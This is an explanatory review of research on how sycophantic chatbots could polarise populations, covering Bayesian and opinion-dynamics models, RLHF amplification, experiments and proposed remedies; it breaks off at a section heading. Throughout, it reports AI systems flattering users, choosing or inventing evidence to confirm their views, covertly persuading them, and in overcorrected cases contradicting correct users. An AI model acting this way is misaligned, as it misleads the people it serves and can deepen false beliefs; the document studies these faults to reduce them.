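# Interventions against belief polarisation amplified by sycophantic language models

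## How agreeable chatbots could divide a population

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, tend to agree with or validate users beyond what the evidence supports. Researchers call this sycophancy. Most of the concern about it has been for individual users. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) cites almost 300 cases in which long conversations with a chatbot left people highly confident of outlandish beliefs. But sycophancy could also divide a population. People already disagree about vaccines, wars and elections, and if each of them asks a chatbot and comes away surer of their original answer, their views move further apart. This is called belief polarisation.

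Researchers have proposed several remedies. Developers could make chatbots agree less, or warn users that chatbots flatter them. Users could see more evidence against what they believe. Well-informed people could be placed where many others will hear them, and people who disagree could meet more often. Companies could change how they train language models and whether everyone uses the same one. So far the case for most of these remedies rests on mathematical models, in which bringing people's beliefs closer together does not always bring them closer to the truth.

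### What counts as sycophancy

Definitions differ over whether a sycophantic reply has to endorse something false. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) use a narrow definition to make sycophancy measurable. They consider prompts in which the user conveys a false belief, and define a model's sycophancy as how strongly, on average, it endorses that belief. Researchers can track this measure through training, but it misses replies that are true but selective, such as answering a worried parent with only a list of real vaccine side effects.

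Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, argue for a definition of sycophancy that would include a true but one-sided reply. They call a response sycophantic when it meets three conditions: the user has expressed a belief, preference or view of themselves; the response shifts towards it; and the shift weakens the response's epistemic integrity, for instance by reducing its scrutiny of a premise, its statement of uncertainty or its mention of relevant alternatives. Agreement and warmth alone do not meet the third condition, so a chatbot can agree that the Earth is round without being sycophantic. This wider definition is more useful for studying polarisation because a one-sided selection of truths can also move people's beliefs apart.

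Much of the tendency to agree with users comes from training on human approval. After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns from their choices to score answers, and the developers then adjust the chatbot towards high-scoring ones. If the raters prefer answers that agree with the user, the scores will favour agreement too. Shapira and colleagues analyse an idealised version of this training, in which each answer's probability is multiplied by a weight that rises exponentially with its score. Agreement then becomes more common exactly when agreeing answers carry a larger average weight than correcting ones. If a model endorsed a false claim in half of its answers before this training, and those answers carry twice the average weight of correcting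 ones, the trained model endorses the claim two times in three. The effect is largest when the model's answers were mixed before training, and it nearly vanishes when the model gave the same answer almost every time.

### Beliefs as log-odds

Most of the formal work treats the chatbot's user as a Bayesian, someone who revises beliefs by the rules of probability whenever evidence comes in. A Bayesian multiplies the current odds that a claim is true by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the new evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false.

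Arbital's *Bayes' rule* gives the example of a friend, Betty, who may or may not be coming to pick someone up. The odds start at 1 to 1. One clue is half as probable if Betty is coming as if she is not, another is four times as probable, and a third is twice as probable. Multiplying ½ by 4 by 2 gives odds of 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. In base 2, the clues are worth −1, +2 and +1, which sum to +2. The logarithm of the odds is called the log-odds. It is zero at even odds, positive when the claim is more likely true than false, and negative when the claim is more likely false. The rest of this section uses natural logarithms, where +1 corresponds to a probability of about 73%, +2 to 88%, +3 to 95% and −1 to 27%.

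Adding clues up in this way is correct only if they are independent. Someone who hears the same rumour from two friends, both of whom got it from the same neighbour, should not count it twice. A sycophantic reply is not independent, because it depends on the opinion the user has just voiced, but this is hard to notice. A user who takes the reply for fresh evidence counts their own belief twice. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, describe the same fault as a sampling problem, in which a sycophantic source draws its examples from the user's hypothesis instead of from the world, as an impartial source would. Both accounts apply even to users who are neither lazy nor biased, and whose only mistake is about where the examples come from.

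### Polarisation, overconfidence and false consensus

Discussions of agreeable chatbots often run three outcomes together. Polarisation is growing distance between people's beliefs, and researchers measure it by the gap between groups or by the variance of opinions. Overconfidence belongs to a single person, who is surer than the evidence warrants. False consensus is a population that agrees on something untrue. (Psychologists also speak of a "false consensus effect", by which they mean people's habit of overestimating how many others share their views. That is a different subject.)

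The differences matter because a measure of one outcome can miss another. In *Opinion dynamics*, Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2026) review the field of that name, which builds mathematical models of how people's opinions change as they influence one another. They report that most researchers consider polarisation greatest when two groups of equal size hold opposite extremes, and least when everybody holds the same opinion, whatever it is. There is no agreed way to rank the cases in between. One common measure is the standard deviation of opinions, scaled to run from 0 to 1. Opinions spread evenly over the whole range then score about 0.58, which the review suggests as a sensible line between consensus and polarisation. A population whose members all share the same dangerous false belief scores 0. Psychologists use the term "group polarization" when the members of a discussion group all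 move further in the direction they already leaned, but in this field's vocabulary that is extremeness, and it need not move people's opinions further apart.

The same chatbot can produce overconfidence, polarisation and false consensus, depending on users' starting beliefs. Batista and Griffiths prove that if many Bayesian users share a starting belief, and each voices a hypothesis with a probability equal to their belief in it, sycophantic conversations leave the average belief unchanged, though each user tends to grow more certain. If a thousand users start at 50% and all end near certainty, about five hundred must end up sure of the claim and five hundred sure of its opposite to keep the average at 50%. All are overconfident, and the population is nearly as polarised as it can be. If all thousand instead start at 90% on a false claim and again end near certainty, about nine hundred end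 up sure of it, which is close to a false consensus.

In simulations by Chandra and colleagues, users start at even odds and talk only to the chatbot, yet some move rapidly towards the truth and others away from it. Polarisation can therefore arise without a social network. A network adds the chance that people will moderate each other's beliefs.

### Two people, each with a chatbot

A small example shows how these forces trade off. It is an illustration made for this text and not a published model. Two people hold log-odds *x* and *y* about the same claim, and each has a sycophantic chatbot. In every round, *x* changes by the sum of these amounts:

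- *s·x*, the chatbot's reinforcement, which pushes people further in the direction they already lean;
- *c·(y − x)*, the pull of the other person;
- *e·(θ − x)*, the pull of the evidence towards *θ*, the log-odds that the whole body of evidence warrants.

The same rule governs *y*, with the two people's places exchanged.

Both social parts of the rule are standard. Starnini and colleagues use the term "assimilation" for a pull towards another person's opinion. With assimilation alone, the rule is a case of the DeGroot model, in which people repeatedly average their opinions with their neighbours' and, in any reasonably connected network, end up agreeing. Reinforcement resembles what the review calls directional updating, in which a message moves people in its own direction whatever they thought before. Of the review's three basic mechanisms, directional updating is the only one under which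 people who hear their own opinion back, as they do from a sycophantic chatbot, move further in the same direction.

Subtracting the rule for *y* from the rule for *x* gives the change in the gap:

new gap = (1 + *s* − 2*c* − *e*) × old gap.

The term *c* counts twice because each person moves towards the other, and *θ* drops out because the evidence draws both people to the same point. Adding the two rules and halving gives the change in the average belief, *m*:

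new *m* = (1 + *s* − *e*)·*m* + *e·θ*.

Here it is *c* that drops out, since whatever contact adds to one person's log-odds it takes from the other's.

If *s* is 0.10, *c* is 0.03 and *e* is zero, the gap grows by 4% a round and doubles in about 18 rounds. Two people who start at 73% and 27% would by then be at 88% and 12%. This value of *s* is plausible. In the main simulations of Chandra and colleagues, each report that a trusting user accepts shifts their log-odds by about 0.41. By a rough calculation, a chatbot that flatters in half of its replies would push such a user, when they are near even odds, by an average of about 0.10·*x* a round.

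Each of three changes turns the growth of the gap into shrinkage:

| Setting | Gap each round | Average each round |
|---|---|---|
| *s* = 0.10, *c* = 0.03, *e* = 0 | × 1.04 | × 1.10 |
| Half the sycophancy (*s* = 0.05) | × 0.99 | × 1.05 |
| Twice the contact (*c* = 0.06) | × 0.98 | × 1.10 |
| Some evidence (*e* = 0.05) | × 0.99 | × 1.05, plus 0.05·*θ* |

The right-hand column shows that doubling the contact, which shrinks the gap fastest, still leaves the average growing by 10% a round. This does no harm if the two people start at equal distances on either side of zero, because their average stays at zero. But suppose that the claim is false and they start at +1.0 and −0.6, or 73% and 35%. After thirty rounds with twice the contact, the gap between them has shrunk by almost half, and they now believe the false claim at 98% and 95%. Measuring only the gap would make the intervention look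 successful, even though the person who initially doubted the claim now believes it.

Halving the sycophancy has a milder form of the same fault. The gap shrinks, but the average still drifts outward at 5% a round. In general, the gap shrinks when *s* is smaller than 2*c* + *e*, so more contact helps to close it. The average settles only when *s* is smaller than *e*, regardless of how much contact there is.

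Between the two thresholds, the outcome depends on the starting point. If the evidence warrants a log-odds of −2 (about 12%), *s* is 0.10 and *e* is 0.05, a pair whose average starts below +2 moves towards the truth, while a pair that starts above +2 moves deeper into error. Even when *e* exceeds *s*, some distortion remains, because the average settles at *e*/(*e* − *s*) times *θ*. With *e* at 0.10 and *s* at 0.05, the pair correctly judges the claim unlikely but is overconfident, ending at −4 (under 2%), twice the log-odds the evidence warrants.

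Whether two people count as polarised can also depend on whether belief is measured in log-odds or in probability, and this choice can change a published result. With contact at its original level and no evidence, the pair that started at +1.0 and −0.6 move apart in log-odds, and after thirty rounds their gap has more than tripled, from 1.6 to 5.2. Their probabilities are then 99.8% and 71%, so the gap in percentage points has narrowed from 38 to 29.

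The example is also too simple because nothing in it stops beliefs from growing for ever. In *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026) model a user who is pulled back towards a resting belief, with a pull that strengthens as the belief becomes more extreme. For a user with no initial lean, weak reinforcement leaves a single resting point at even odds. Once reinforcement passes a threshold, that point becomes unstable and two new ones appear, one on each side. A slight nudge at the start then decides which one the user reaches. The straight-line rule used here is best read as describing the early rounds.

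### Where one can intervene

The terms of the example correspond to possible points of intervention. The most direct is **the reply**, since a chatbot that agrees less has a smaller *s*. Another is **the user's reading of the reply**. Ghosh and colleagues express the strength of reinforcement as the product of how strongly the chatbot echoes the user and how receptive the user is to flattery. Halving either factor halves the reinforcement, so an effective warning label could in principle reduce it as much as a change to the chatbot.

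**The evidence** enters through *e* and *θ*, and it is the only term that ties the average to the truth. That tie can weaken when the chatbot chooses which evidence to show. Ghosh and colleagues find that if the chatbot selects evidence that favours the user's existing view, the evidence term also reinforces that view. A measure that appears to increase *e* can then increase *s* instead.

**The ties** between people determine *c*. More contact between people who disagree closes gaps, with the drawback already described. A neighbour who has the facts and never changes their view pulls on *x* in the same way as evidence does, because *c·(y − x)* with *y* fixed at *θ* has the same form as the evidence term. This is the reasoning behind proposals to place well-informed people at the hubs of a network, the points with far more connections than most.

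**Model training** affects all of these because it sets *s* for millions of users at once. It also determines whether people consult one shared model or many tailored ones. A shared model with its own leaning would draw everyone towards the same position, which would close the gaps between their views even if that position was wrong.

Konigsberg (2026) argues in *The Sycophancy Externality* that interventions outside the individual conversation deserve more attention. Developers who judge a chatbot by its effects on its users will invest too little in a remedy, because some of the harm falls on people those users talk to later. Possible interventions include changes to training, labels that show where content came from, friction on rapid resharing, and institutional changes that make developers bear more of the social cost.

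### Which models contain a chatbot, a network or both

No single model covers all of these places, and many results come from models that leave out either the sycophantic chatbot or the network. Chandra and colleagues, Batista and Griffiths, and *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* all model a chatbot with one user, so any polarisation in such work means that separate users drift apart without ever meeting. Konigsberg adds one listener, who talks with the user afterwards, and treats each further listener as a separate conversation. The listeners never influence the user in return, so influence cannot circulate as it would in a network.

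Several other models also include a social network, but their AI does not flatter the person using it. *Extending the Hegselmann-Krause Model of Opinion Dynamics to include AI Oracles* (Allen G., 2025) models an interacting community with one AI that reports the average of its members' opinions. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (2026) likewise models an AI that reports a summary of current beliefs to people who are learning from their neighbours. It compares their final beliefs with those they would hold if they had made the best use of their initial information. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), the AI edits the messages that people send each other, so it distorts the communication between them. These models are relevant to shared errors and the spread of bias, but much less so to what happens when every user hears a different agreeable answer.

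*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) comes closer to modelling sycophancy. It combines a social network with an AI that pulls each user towards a target based on that user's own past views. Like sycophancy, this pull is tailored to each user, but unlike the force *s·x*, it holds people where they were and does not by itself push them towards more extreme views.

*Teacher Knows It Best* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) combines a sycophantic chatbot, a network and a remedy. They describe it as, to the best of their knowledge, the first analysis in which each person is exposed to both the chatbot and their neighbours. The equation for an ordinary person contains a reinforcement term and a sum of pulls from neighbours, in the same form as *s·x* and *c·(y − x)*, along with random noise and the restoring tendency from their earlier model. The remedy is a small number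 of informed people at the hubs. The main result is how long the average belief takes to leave the false side, and the derivation assumes that ordinary people stay close to that average. The model therefore shows how a population might escape a false consensus, but it is much less informative about whether the same remedy would close a gap between two camps.

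## Making the chatbot agree less

The most direct remedy is to make the chatbot flatter less often. Chandra and colleagues provide the strongest argument for this. The user in their simulations reasons perfectly but still sometimes becomes certain of something false, and this happens more often the more the chatbot flatters. The problem therefore comes from the chatbot's replies, and advising users to think harder will not fix it.

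### One round of conversation

The user in the model is deciding between two possibilities, such as vaccines being safe or dangerous. In the simulations, the first is true, and the user starts out considering both equally likely. Each round has four steps.

1. The user voices a view, picked at random in proportion to their current belief. Someone who is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous voices that view in 70% of rounds.
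2. The chatbot privately sees two pieces of evidence, such as two news headlines. Each points towards the truth with probability 0.6 and away from it with probability 0.4.
3. The chatbot reports one piece. With probability π, the sycophancy rate, it gives whichever report will most strengthen the view the user has just voiced, and it may make that report up. Otherwise it picks one of the two pieces at random and reports it truthfully.
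4. The user revises their belief by Bayes' rule.

A naive user takes every report as impartial, so each one multiplies or divides the user's odds by 1.5 (0.6/0.4). The sycophantic strategy is to support whatever the user said last, regardless of the conclusion. But each report changes what the user is likely to say next, and therefore which view the chatbot will support in the next round.

Chandra and colleagues count a conversation as a catastrophic delusional spiral if the user reaches 99% confidence in the false claim at any point in its 100 rounds. A user who starts at even odds needs 12 more misleading reports than accurate ones to reach that level. They simulated 10,000 conversations for each value of π, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

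### How spirals increase with sycophancy

With an impartial chatbot, naive users almost never spiral. The rate is already significantly higher at π = 0.1 and keeps rising, reaching half of all users at π = 1. At that point the replies carry no information about the world, and users' final beliefs depend on what their first opinions happened to be. Konigsberg rebuilt the simulation with 50 rounds and got rates of 44.5% at π = 0.8 and 50.6% at π = 1. Most of the other users become sure of the truth.

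To separate the effect of flattery from that of fabrication, Chandra and colleagues ran a comparison with a chatbot that fabricates just as often but at random, regardless of the user's view. This chatbot also causes spirals, but significantly fewer at every π above zero. In a calculation made for this text, about 23% of naive users pass the 99% mark within 100 rounds when every report is random, compared with about half when every report flatters. Random errors tend to cancel out, whereas a flattering error makes another in the same direction more likely.

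Some evidence of this loop comes from outside simulations. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) analyses chat logs from users who reported psychological harm. Users endorsed a delusion in 15.3% of their messages and chatbots in 28.6% of theirs. A statistical model in which each side influences the other fitted the logs significantly better than one that left out the chatbot's influence on the user. The sample includes only users who reported harm, so it cannot be used to estimate how common such loops are.

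### A chatbot that says only true things

A chatbot could be prevented from fabricating, perhaps by requiring it to draw its answers from reliable documents, but it could still be sycophantic by choosing which true things to say. In the simulations, this causes fewer spirals than fabrication does, but the rate of spirals still rises with π and is significantly above the impartial baseline even at π = 0.1.

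Suppose the user in the model voices the false view. Both pieces of evidence point towards the truth in 36% of rounds (0.6 × 0.6). In the other 64%, the chatbot has at least one real fact that supports the mistake, and a sycophantic chatbot will present it. An impartial chatbot would present a misleading fact in only 40% of rounds.

From this one can work out how much sycophancy it takes to stop a confident, mistaken, naive user from drifting back to the truth. The following calculation was made for this text and does not appear in the paper. Accurate and misleading reports move the user's log-odds by equal amounts, so the drift stops when half of the reports are misleading. A user who is nearly certain voices the false view in nearly every round. If the chatbot may fabricate, every sycophantic reply is then misleading, and the drift stops when

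π × 1 + (1 − π) × 0.4 = 0.5, which gives π = 1/6.

If the chatbot may say only true things, the condition becomes

π × 0.64 + (1 − π) × 0.4 = 0.5, which gives π = 5/12, or about 0.42.

Below these rates, users drift on average towards the truth whatever they currently believe, because less certain users voice the false view less often and receive fewer misleading replies. Given enough rounds, everyone reaches the truth, so any polarisation is temporary. Above these rates, some users become increasingly certain of the falsehood and never return, so the population can stay divided permanently.

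Spirals also happen below the thresholds, because the drift is only an average. Even an impartial chatbot sometimes produces a long unlucky run of misleading facts. If the number of rounds is unlimited, the chance that misleading facts ever outnumber the others by 12 is (2/3)¹², or about 0.8%. Sycophancy makes such runs more likely to continue, because a user who has heard several misleading facts voices the false view more often and then hears more of them. It also slows recovery. At π = 0.1, with fabrication allowed, the average pull back to the truth on a confident, mistaken user is only two-fifths as strong as with an impartial chatbot. Chandra and colleagues count a spiral even if the user later recovers, which is reasonable because the user may already have acted on the false belief, for example by cancelling a vaccination.

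The table extends the calculation to other sycophancy rates. It gives the chance that a naive user who starts at even odds ever reaches 99% confidence in the false claim. The calculation treats the user's log-odds as a random walk in equal steps, where the chance of a step in each direction depends on the current belief.

| Sycophancy rate π | Chatbot may fabricate | Chatbot says only true things |
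|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 0.1 | 3% | 1.3% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 6% |
| 0.8 | 44% | 12% |
| 1 | 50% | 15% |

The figure for fabrication at π = 0.8 agrees with Konigsberg's simulated 44.5% within sampling error. The chances would be somewhat lower over only 100 rounds, mainly where the drift is weak.

A ban on fabrication looks very effective on these numbers in large part because the chatbot has only two facts to choose from, a number that Chandra and colleagues picked for convenience. With ten facts, at least one would support the mistaken view in 99.4% of rounds, and the threshold for truth-only sycophancy would fall from 0.42 to 0.17, almost the same as the threshold for fabrication. On a subject like vaccine safety, a real chatbot has far more than ten true statements to choose from.

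Stronger evidence has the opposite effect. If each fact pointed towards the truth with a probability above about 0.71, a truth-only chatbot with two facts could not stop the drift towards the truth even at π = 1, because both facts would point that way in more than half of all rounds. Restricting a chatbot to the truth therefore protects users best when the evidence is clear and there are few facts to choose from, which is not the case for most questions that divide a population.

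### Users who know about the flattery

In the remaining simulations the user is informed, meaning they know the chatbot may be sycophantic but not how often. They start by treating every value of π as equally likely, and after each reply they revise both their estimate of π and their belief about the claim. If the chatbot keeps agreeing whichever view they voice, they infer a high π and give its reports less weight.

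Informing users greatly lowers the rate of spirals. Chandra and colleagues plot the results for informed users on a scale that ends at about 1.5%, and those for naive users on one that ends at about 60%. The rate for informed users is still significantly above the impartial baseline for values of π from 0.1 to 0.5. It declines from 0.6 upwards because constant flattery is easy to detect. Users who detect it mostly stay near even odds, so they avoid the false belief but learn very little.

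Combining the two remedies does not remove the problem either. When an informed user talks to a truth-only chatbot, the rate is much lower than for naive users, but it is still significantly above the baseline once π reaches 0.2. A truth-only chatbot also misleads informed users more effectively than one that fabricates, so banning fabrication can weaken the protection that awareness gives. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selected facts are harder to detect statistically than invented ones, which makes the user slower to become suspicious.

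Chandra and colleagues conclude that developers should address sycophancy directly. They add that small rates matter at this scale, citing OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who remarked that 0.1% of a billion users is a million people. Lower sycophancy also reduces what a user passes on to others, much more than awareness alone does.

### Examples drawn from the user's own hypothesis

Chandra and colleagues simulated their users, while Batista and Griffiths tested a similar mechanism on people. Batista and Griffiths also proved that sycophantic conversations leave the average belief unchanged. The proof relies on users voicing hypotheses in proportion to how strongly they believe them, so that the chatbot's examples appear exactly as often as the users expected.

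Someone might be 80% sure that a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and 20% sure that it lands tails 60% of the time. A chatbot that invents tosses to fit whichever hypothesis the person voices will report heads in 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 56%, of rounds. Heads raises the person's belief in the first hypothesis to about 86% and tails lowers it to about 73%, so the average, weighted by how often each result is reported, stays at 80%. Over many rounds, the invented tosses still move each person towards certainty in one hypothesis or the other.

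Batista and Griffiths recruited 557 people to play a version of a classic psychological puzzle with a chatbot based on GPT-5.1. Participants saw the sequence 2-4-6 and had to guess the rule behind it. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but many people first think of something narrower, such as numbers that increase by two. In each of three rounds, participants saw a sequence, stated their guess and rated how likely it was to be correct. The later sequences that the chatbot was told to choose all fitted the true rule. The chatbot received different instructions for each of the five groups.

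| Chatbot's instructions | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|
| Show even-number sequences from a random list | 29.5% |
| Show sequences that contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% |
| Praise and validate the participant, with no instruction about sequences | 11.8% |
| Show sequences that fit the participant's guess | 8.4% |
| Run the game, with no further instruction | 5.9% |

People found the rule no more often with the ordinary chatbot than with the one that confirmed every guess, and five times as often with random sequences. But their confidence, on a scale of 0 to 100, rose by 9.5 points with confirming sequences and by 5.4 with the ordinary chatbot, while it fell by 20.6 points with contradicting sequences and by 56.8 with random ones.

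The most useful finding for designing a less agreeable chatbot may be that participants found the rule about twice as often when the chatbot ignored their guess and gave random sequences as when it gave sequences chosen to contradict the guess. A sequence chosen to contradict one wrong guess rules out that guess, whereas a varied sample can rule out several. This fits the analysis, in which the ideal source ignores the user's opinion.

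The experiment lasted about five minutes, and participants had no deep stake in whether the rule was about even numbers. Political beliefs may be harder to shift, as Batista and Griffiths acknowledge, or chatbots may be more deferential about them. Confirming and contradicting sequences differed clearly in their effect on confidence, but the difference in how often people discovered the rule was not statistically significant. Also, 16.1% of the random-sequence group left without giving a final confidence rating, against 1.8% of the confirming group, so the fall of 56.8 points may be somewhat inaccurate. The result for the ordinary chatbot is still worrying, because it had no instruction to flatter users.

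### How sycophantic real chatbots are

It is hard to say whether real chatbots are above or below the thresholds of 1/6 and 0.42. Chandra and colleagues roughly estimate π at 50% to 70%, based on SycEval, a benchmark by Fanous and colleagues. According to Batista and Griffiths, models in that benchmark behaved sycophantically in 58.2% of cases, but changed a correct answer to an incorrect one in only 14.7%. The first figure is well above both thresholds, and the second is just below the lower one. Neither figure measures π exactly, because giving in to a user's objection is different from selecting evidence to please the user.

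The rate also depends heavily on the question. In *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), which tests models on medical questions, the rate was 16.6% for questions about epidemiology and risk factors and between 1.8% and 5.5% for the other four types. It varied more between questions than between models. The models were also more sycophantic towards users presented as physicians than towards laypeople, with odds 2.6 times as high in longer conversations. A chatbot with a low average rate could therefore still exceed a threshold on the few subjects where people disagree most, or with the users others are most likely to believe.

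### Lowering the rate

Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute tested a simple method in *Ask Don't Tell*. They wrote 40 yes-or-no questions on debatable matters, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds, and turned each into ten statements of the same claim. Some were plain assertions, while others began with "I believe" or "I am convinced". They put all 440 questions and statements to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and two language models graded the replies from 0 to 15 for flattery, excessive agreement and three related faults.

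Questions drew almost no sycophancy, while replies to statements of the same claims scored higher by 24 percentage points of the scale. Replies were also more sycophantic the more certain the user sounded. Chandra and colleagues keep the sycophancy parameter π the same whatever the user believes. If real chatbots flatter the most convinced users most, π is highest for users who have already moved to an extreme, and they will find it harder to move back than users in the model do.

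Dubois and colleagues instructed the chatbot to restate the user's message as a question without pronouns, and then to answer the question. In another version, a separate model rewrote the message and passed on only the question. The researchers compared both methods with an instruction to answer "without being sycophantic". Going by their published coefficients, the plain instruction cut the odds of a reply exceeding any given sycophancy score by a factor of about 1.9, compared with no remedy. Restating the message as a question cut them by a factor of 2.6, and using a separate model by 5.4.

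In the Bayesian models, a reply can favour the user's view only if the chatbot has information about that view, which may explain why rewriting works. The separate model removes most signs of the view before the message reaches the answering model, which is close to setting π to zero for that message. In a longer conversation, earlier messages or stored information about the user could still reveal the view, and Dubois and colleagues tested only single exchanges with artificial prompts. Their questions also had no correct answers, so the experiment does not show whether the replies became more accurate.

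Developers could also act during training. Shapira and colleagues explain how training on human approval can amplify agreement, and they derive a correction. They look for the model closest to the one this training would ordinarily produce, among those no more sycophantic than the model was beforehand. This stops training from making the problem worse, but it leaves any existing sycophancy in place.

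Removing the reward for agreement may not be enough to stop sycophancy. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) models a company that wants its chatbot to look reliable to users who are unsure how reliable it is. If users check surprising answers more often than expected ones, answers close to their existing views get less scrutiny. When the advertised precision is high enough, this makes flattery worthwhile even without any reward for agreement. If users check all answers equally, the chatbot does better by exaggerating instead, because bolder answers look like those of a more reliable source. The incentive to flatter fades as the chatbot's real precision approaches what the company advertises, so in this model more modest advertising would also reduce sycophancy.

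### The cost to users who are right

A chatbot that has learned to resist its users may also resist them when they are right. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) measured how often models changed their answers to factual questions when contradicted by a user, and when contradicted by a source described as trustworthy, such as a textbook. In half of the cases, the model's first answer was wrong and the suggestion was correct. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion much less often than Claude Sonnet 5 (21% against 78%), but it also followed the trustworthy source much less often (27% against 98%). Instructions not to be sycophantic had a similar effect within a single model, making it less responsive to both users and good sources.

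This could undo much of the benefit for polarisation. In the two-person example from the previous section, the average belief settles only if the chatbot's reinforcement, *s*, is weaker than the pull of the evidence, *e*. A chatbot that dismisses a sound new study along with the user's unsupported opinion may lower both *s* and *e*. If both fall by half, beliefs change more slowly but still move towards the same outcome.

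The trade-off may come partly from making models answer too quickly. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) challenged small open models with the words "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" When Qwen3-4B had to answer without reasoning, steering (adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity) reduced the share of correct answers it abandoned from 6.1% to zero. But steering also reduced the share of wrong answers it corrected, from 13.8% to 1.5%.

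When the same model was not steered and could reply in up to 1,024 tokens (several hundred words), it corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers and abandoned 13.6% of its right ones. Its accuracy after the challenge rose by 5.7 percentage points. Other measurements of the models' internal activity suggest that abandoning right answers and correcting wrong ones become separate processes when the model can finish its reasoning. This is encouraging, but Lee steered the models only when their replies were short or absent, so we don't yet know whether steering full-length replies would preserve the useful corrections.

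Steering can even make a model disagree with plain facts. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), a steering method meant to reduce sycophancy cut a model's agreement with correct factual statements from 100% to 70% when the prompts were neutrally worded. The drop was only 3% with casual, friendly prompts, so an evaluation that used only those prompts would have missed most of the damage.

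The usual scores also detect this kind of overcorrection poorly. On the scale that Dubois and colleagues use, a reply that needlessly contradicts the user can get the best possible score, zero, as easily as a balanced one. Even occasional contradiction could do harm. Suppose that a chatbot is impartial except that, in some share of its replies, it gives the report most opposed to the user's view and may invent it. By the earlier threshold calculation, a share of one in six is enough to stop a confident, naive user who is right from learning any more. At higher shares, such users become less sure of the truth. Users who are wrong would also lose confidence, so the gap between the two camps would shrink, and a study that measured only polarisation would count this as a success.

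### Keeping the warmth

People may also miss the kindness of a more agreeable chatbot. Dubois and colleagues warn that aggressive measures against sycophancy could make a chatbot seem less empathetic where emotional support is appropriate, and that rewriting a message can subtly change what the user meant. For example, if a system rewrites "I'm convinced I'll never get better" as a question about whether recovery is possible, the chatbot may give a balanced answer that the user didn't ask for.

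Some measures of sycophancy hardly distinguish flattery from good manners. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) examined human-written replies that had been revised to follow a framework for receptive conversation, which includes showing that one has listened and putting things positively. Almost every revised reply counted as validating or as more positive, and measured social sycophancy went up. Training a chatbot to score low on such a measure would therefore discourage it from showing that it has listened.

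A chatbot can in principle be warm without presenting biased evidence. In Batista and Griffiths' experiment, 11.8% of participants discovered the rule with a chatbot told to praise them, compared with 5.9% with the ordinary chatbot. The numbers are too small to conclude that praise helps, but there is no sign that praise kept people from finding the rule. This is consistent with the Bayesian models, in which beliefs depend entirely on which evidence the chatbot reports. A friendly chatbot that chose its evidence impartially would have a π of zero. It might be less popular than one that agrees with users, which is a problem for companies that compete for them.

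### What a social network would change

In Chandra and colleagues' model, users get information only from the chatbot. This probably overstates the chatbot's influence, since a real person with doubts about vaccines can also ask a doctor or read a newspaper, and any impartial source they trust raises the amount of flattery needed to keep them from returning to the truth. But friends and relatives may use flattering chatbots too. If they share the user's mistake, their opinions add to the misleading reports and reduce the amount of flattery needed.

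Reducing sycophancy would also repair an existing division only slowly. With an impartial chatbot, a naive user who is 99% sure of a falsehood needs about 60 rounds, on average, to return to 50%. That assumes they keep asking about the subject and trust the answers as much as they did when the chatbot agreed with them.

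## Warning users, and what still reaches the people they talk to

A warning leaves the chatbot's replies unchanged but is meant to change how the user reads them. It costs far less than retraining a model, and in the Bayesian simulations, users who know about the flattery rarely spiral, which suggests that a warning should help a great deal. But once simulated users suspect flattery, they discount the chatbot's replies by exactly the right amount, and real people may not. Chandra and colleagues mention two men, Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, who each came to suspect that their chatbot was flattering them but kept spiralling. They also cite studies in which some people who noticed the flattery grew sceptical, while others accepted it or even liked it.

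Even a warning that worked perfectly might protect only the person who read it. Users talk to friends and colleagues, who have seen no warning and may not know that a chatbot was involved.

### Warnings about a chatbot that argues

The best evidence for warnings comes from research on chatbots that try to change people's minds. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans in total. Some participants first read a short text explaining that language models can be prompted to persuade and may present information selectively. All participants then discussed a political topic with a chatbot instructed to shift their view. Without the warning, attitudes moved by about 8 points on a 100-point scale. The warning cut that movement by 48%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points,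 and did not significantly reduce general trust in AI. Also telling people which side the chatbot would argue for made no detectable further difference.

A label that only identifies the chatbot as an AI does much less. The EU's AI Act has required providers to tell users this since August 2026. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested such a label on 1,500 British adults, each of whom talked to a chatbot that argued for a particular policy. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points with no label and by 13.1 points with a prominent "AI-generated" one. It rose by only 6.3 points when participants also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the instruction to hide its aim. The plain label probably failed because participants already knew what it said, since at least 98% of every group, labelled or not, knew they had talked to an AI. The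 news site The Decoder describes a study in *Science* with a similar result for sycophantic advice, in which people who knew that a reply came from an AI were no less influenced by it.

These successes may not carry over to flattery. In Orchinik and Rand's experiments, the chatbot argued against anyone who had a clear opinion, so the warning gave participants a reason to keep a view they already liked. A user warned about sycophancy instead has to doubt replies that support their view. A general warning that chatbots are biased could also help preserve existing divisions, because the chatbot pushed people on both sides of a question towards the opposite side, which tends to bring them together, and the warning halved that push.

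### A warning about flattery

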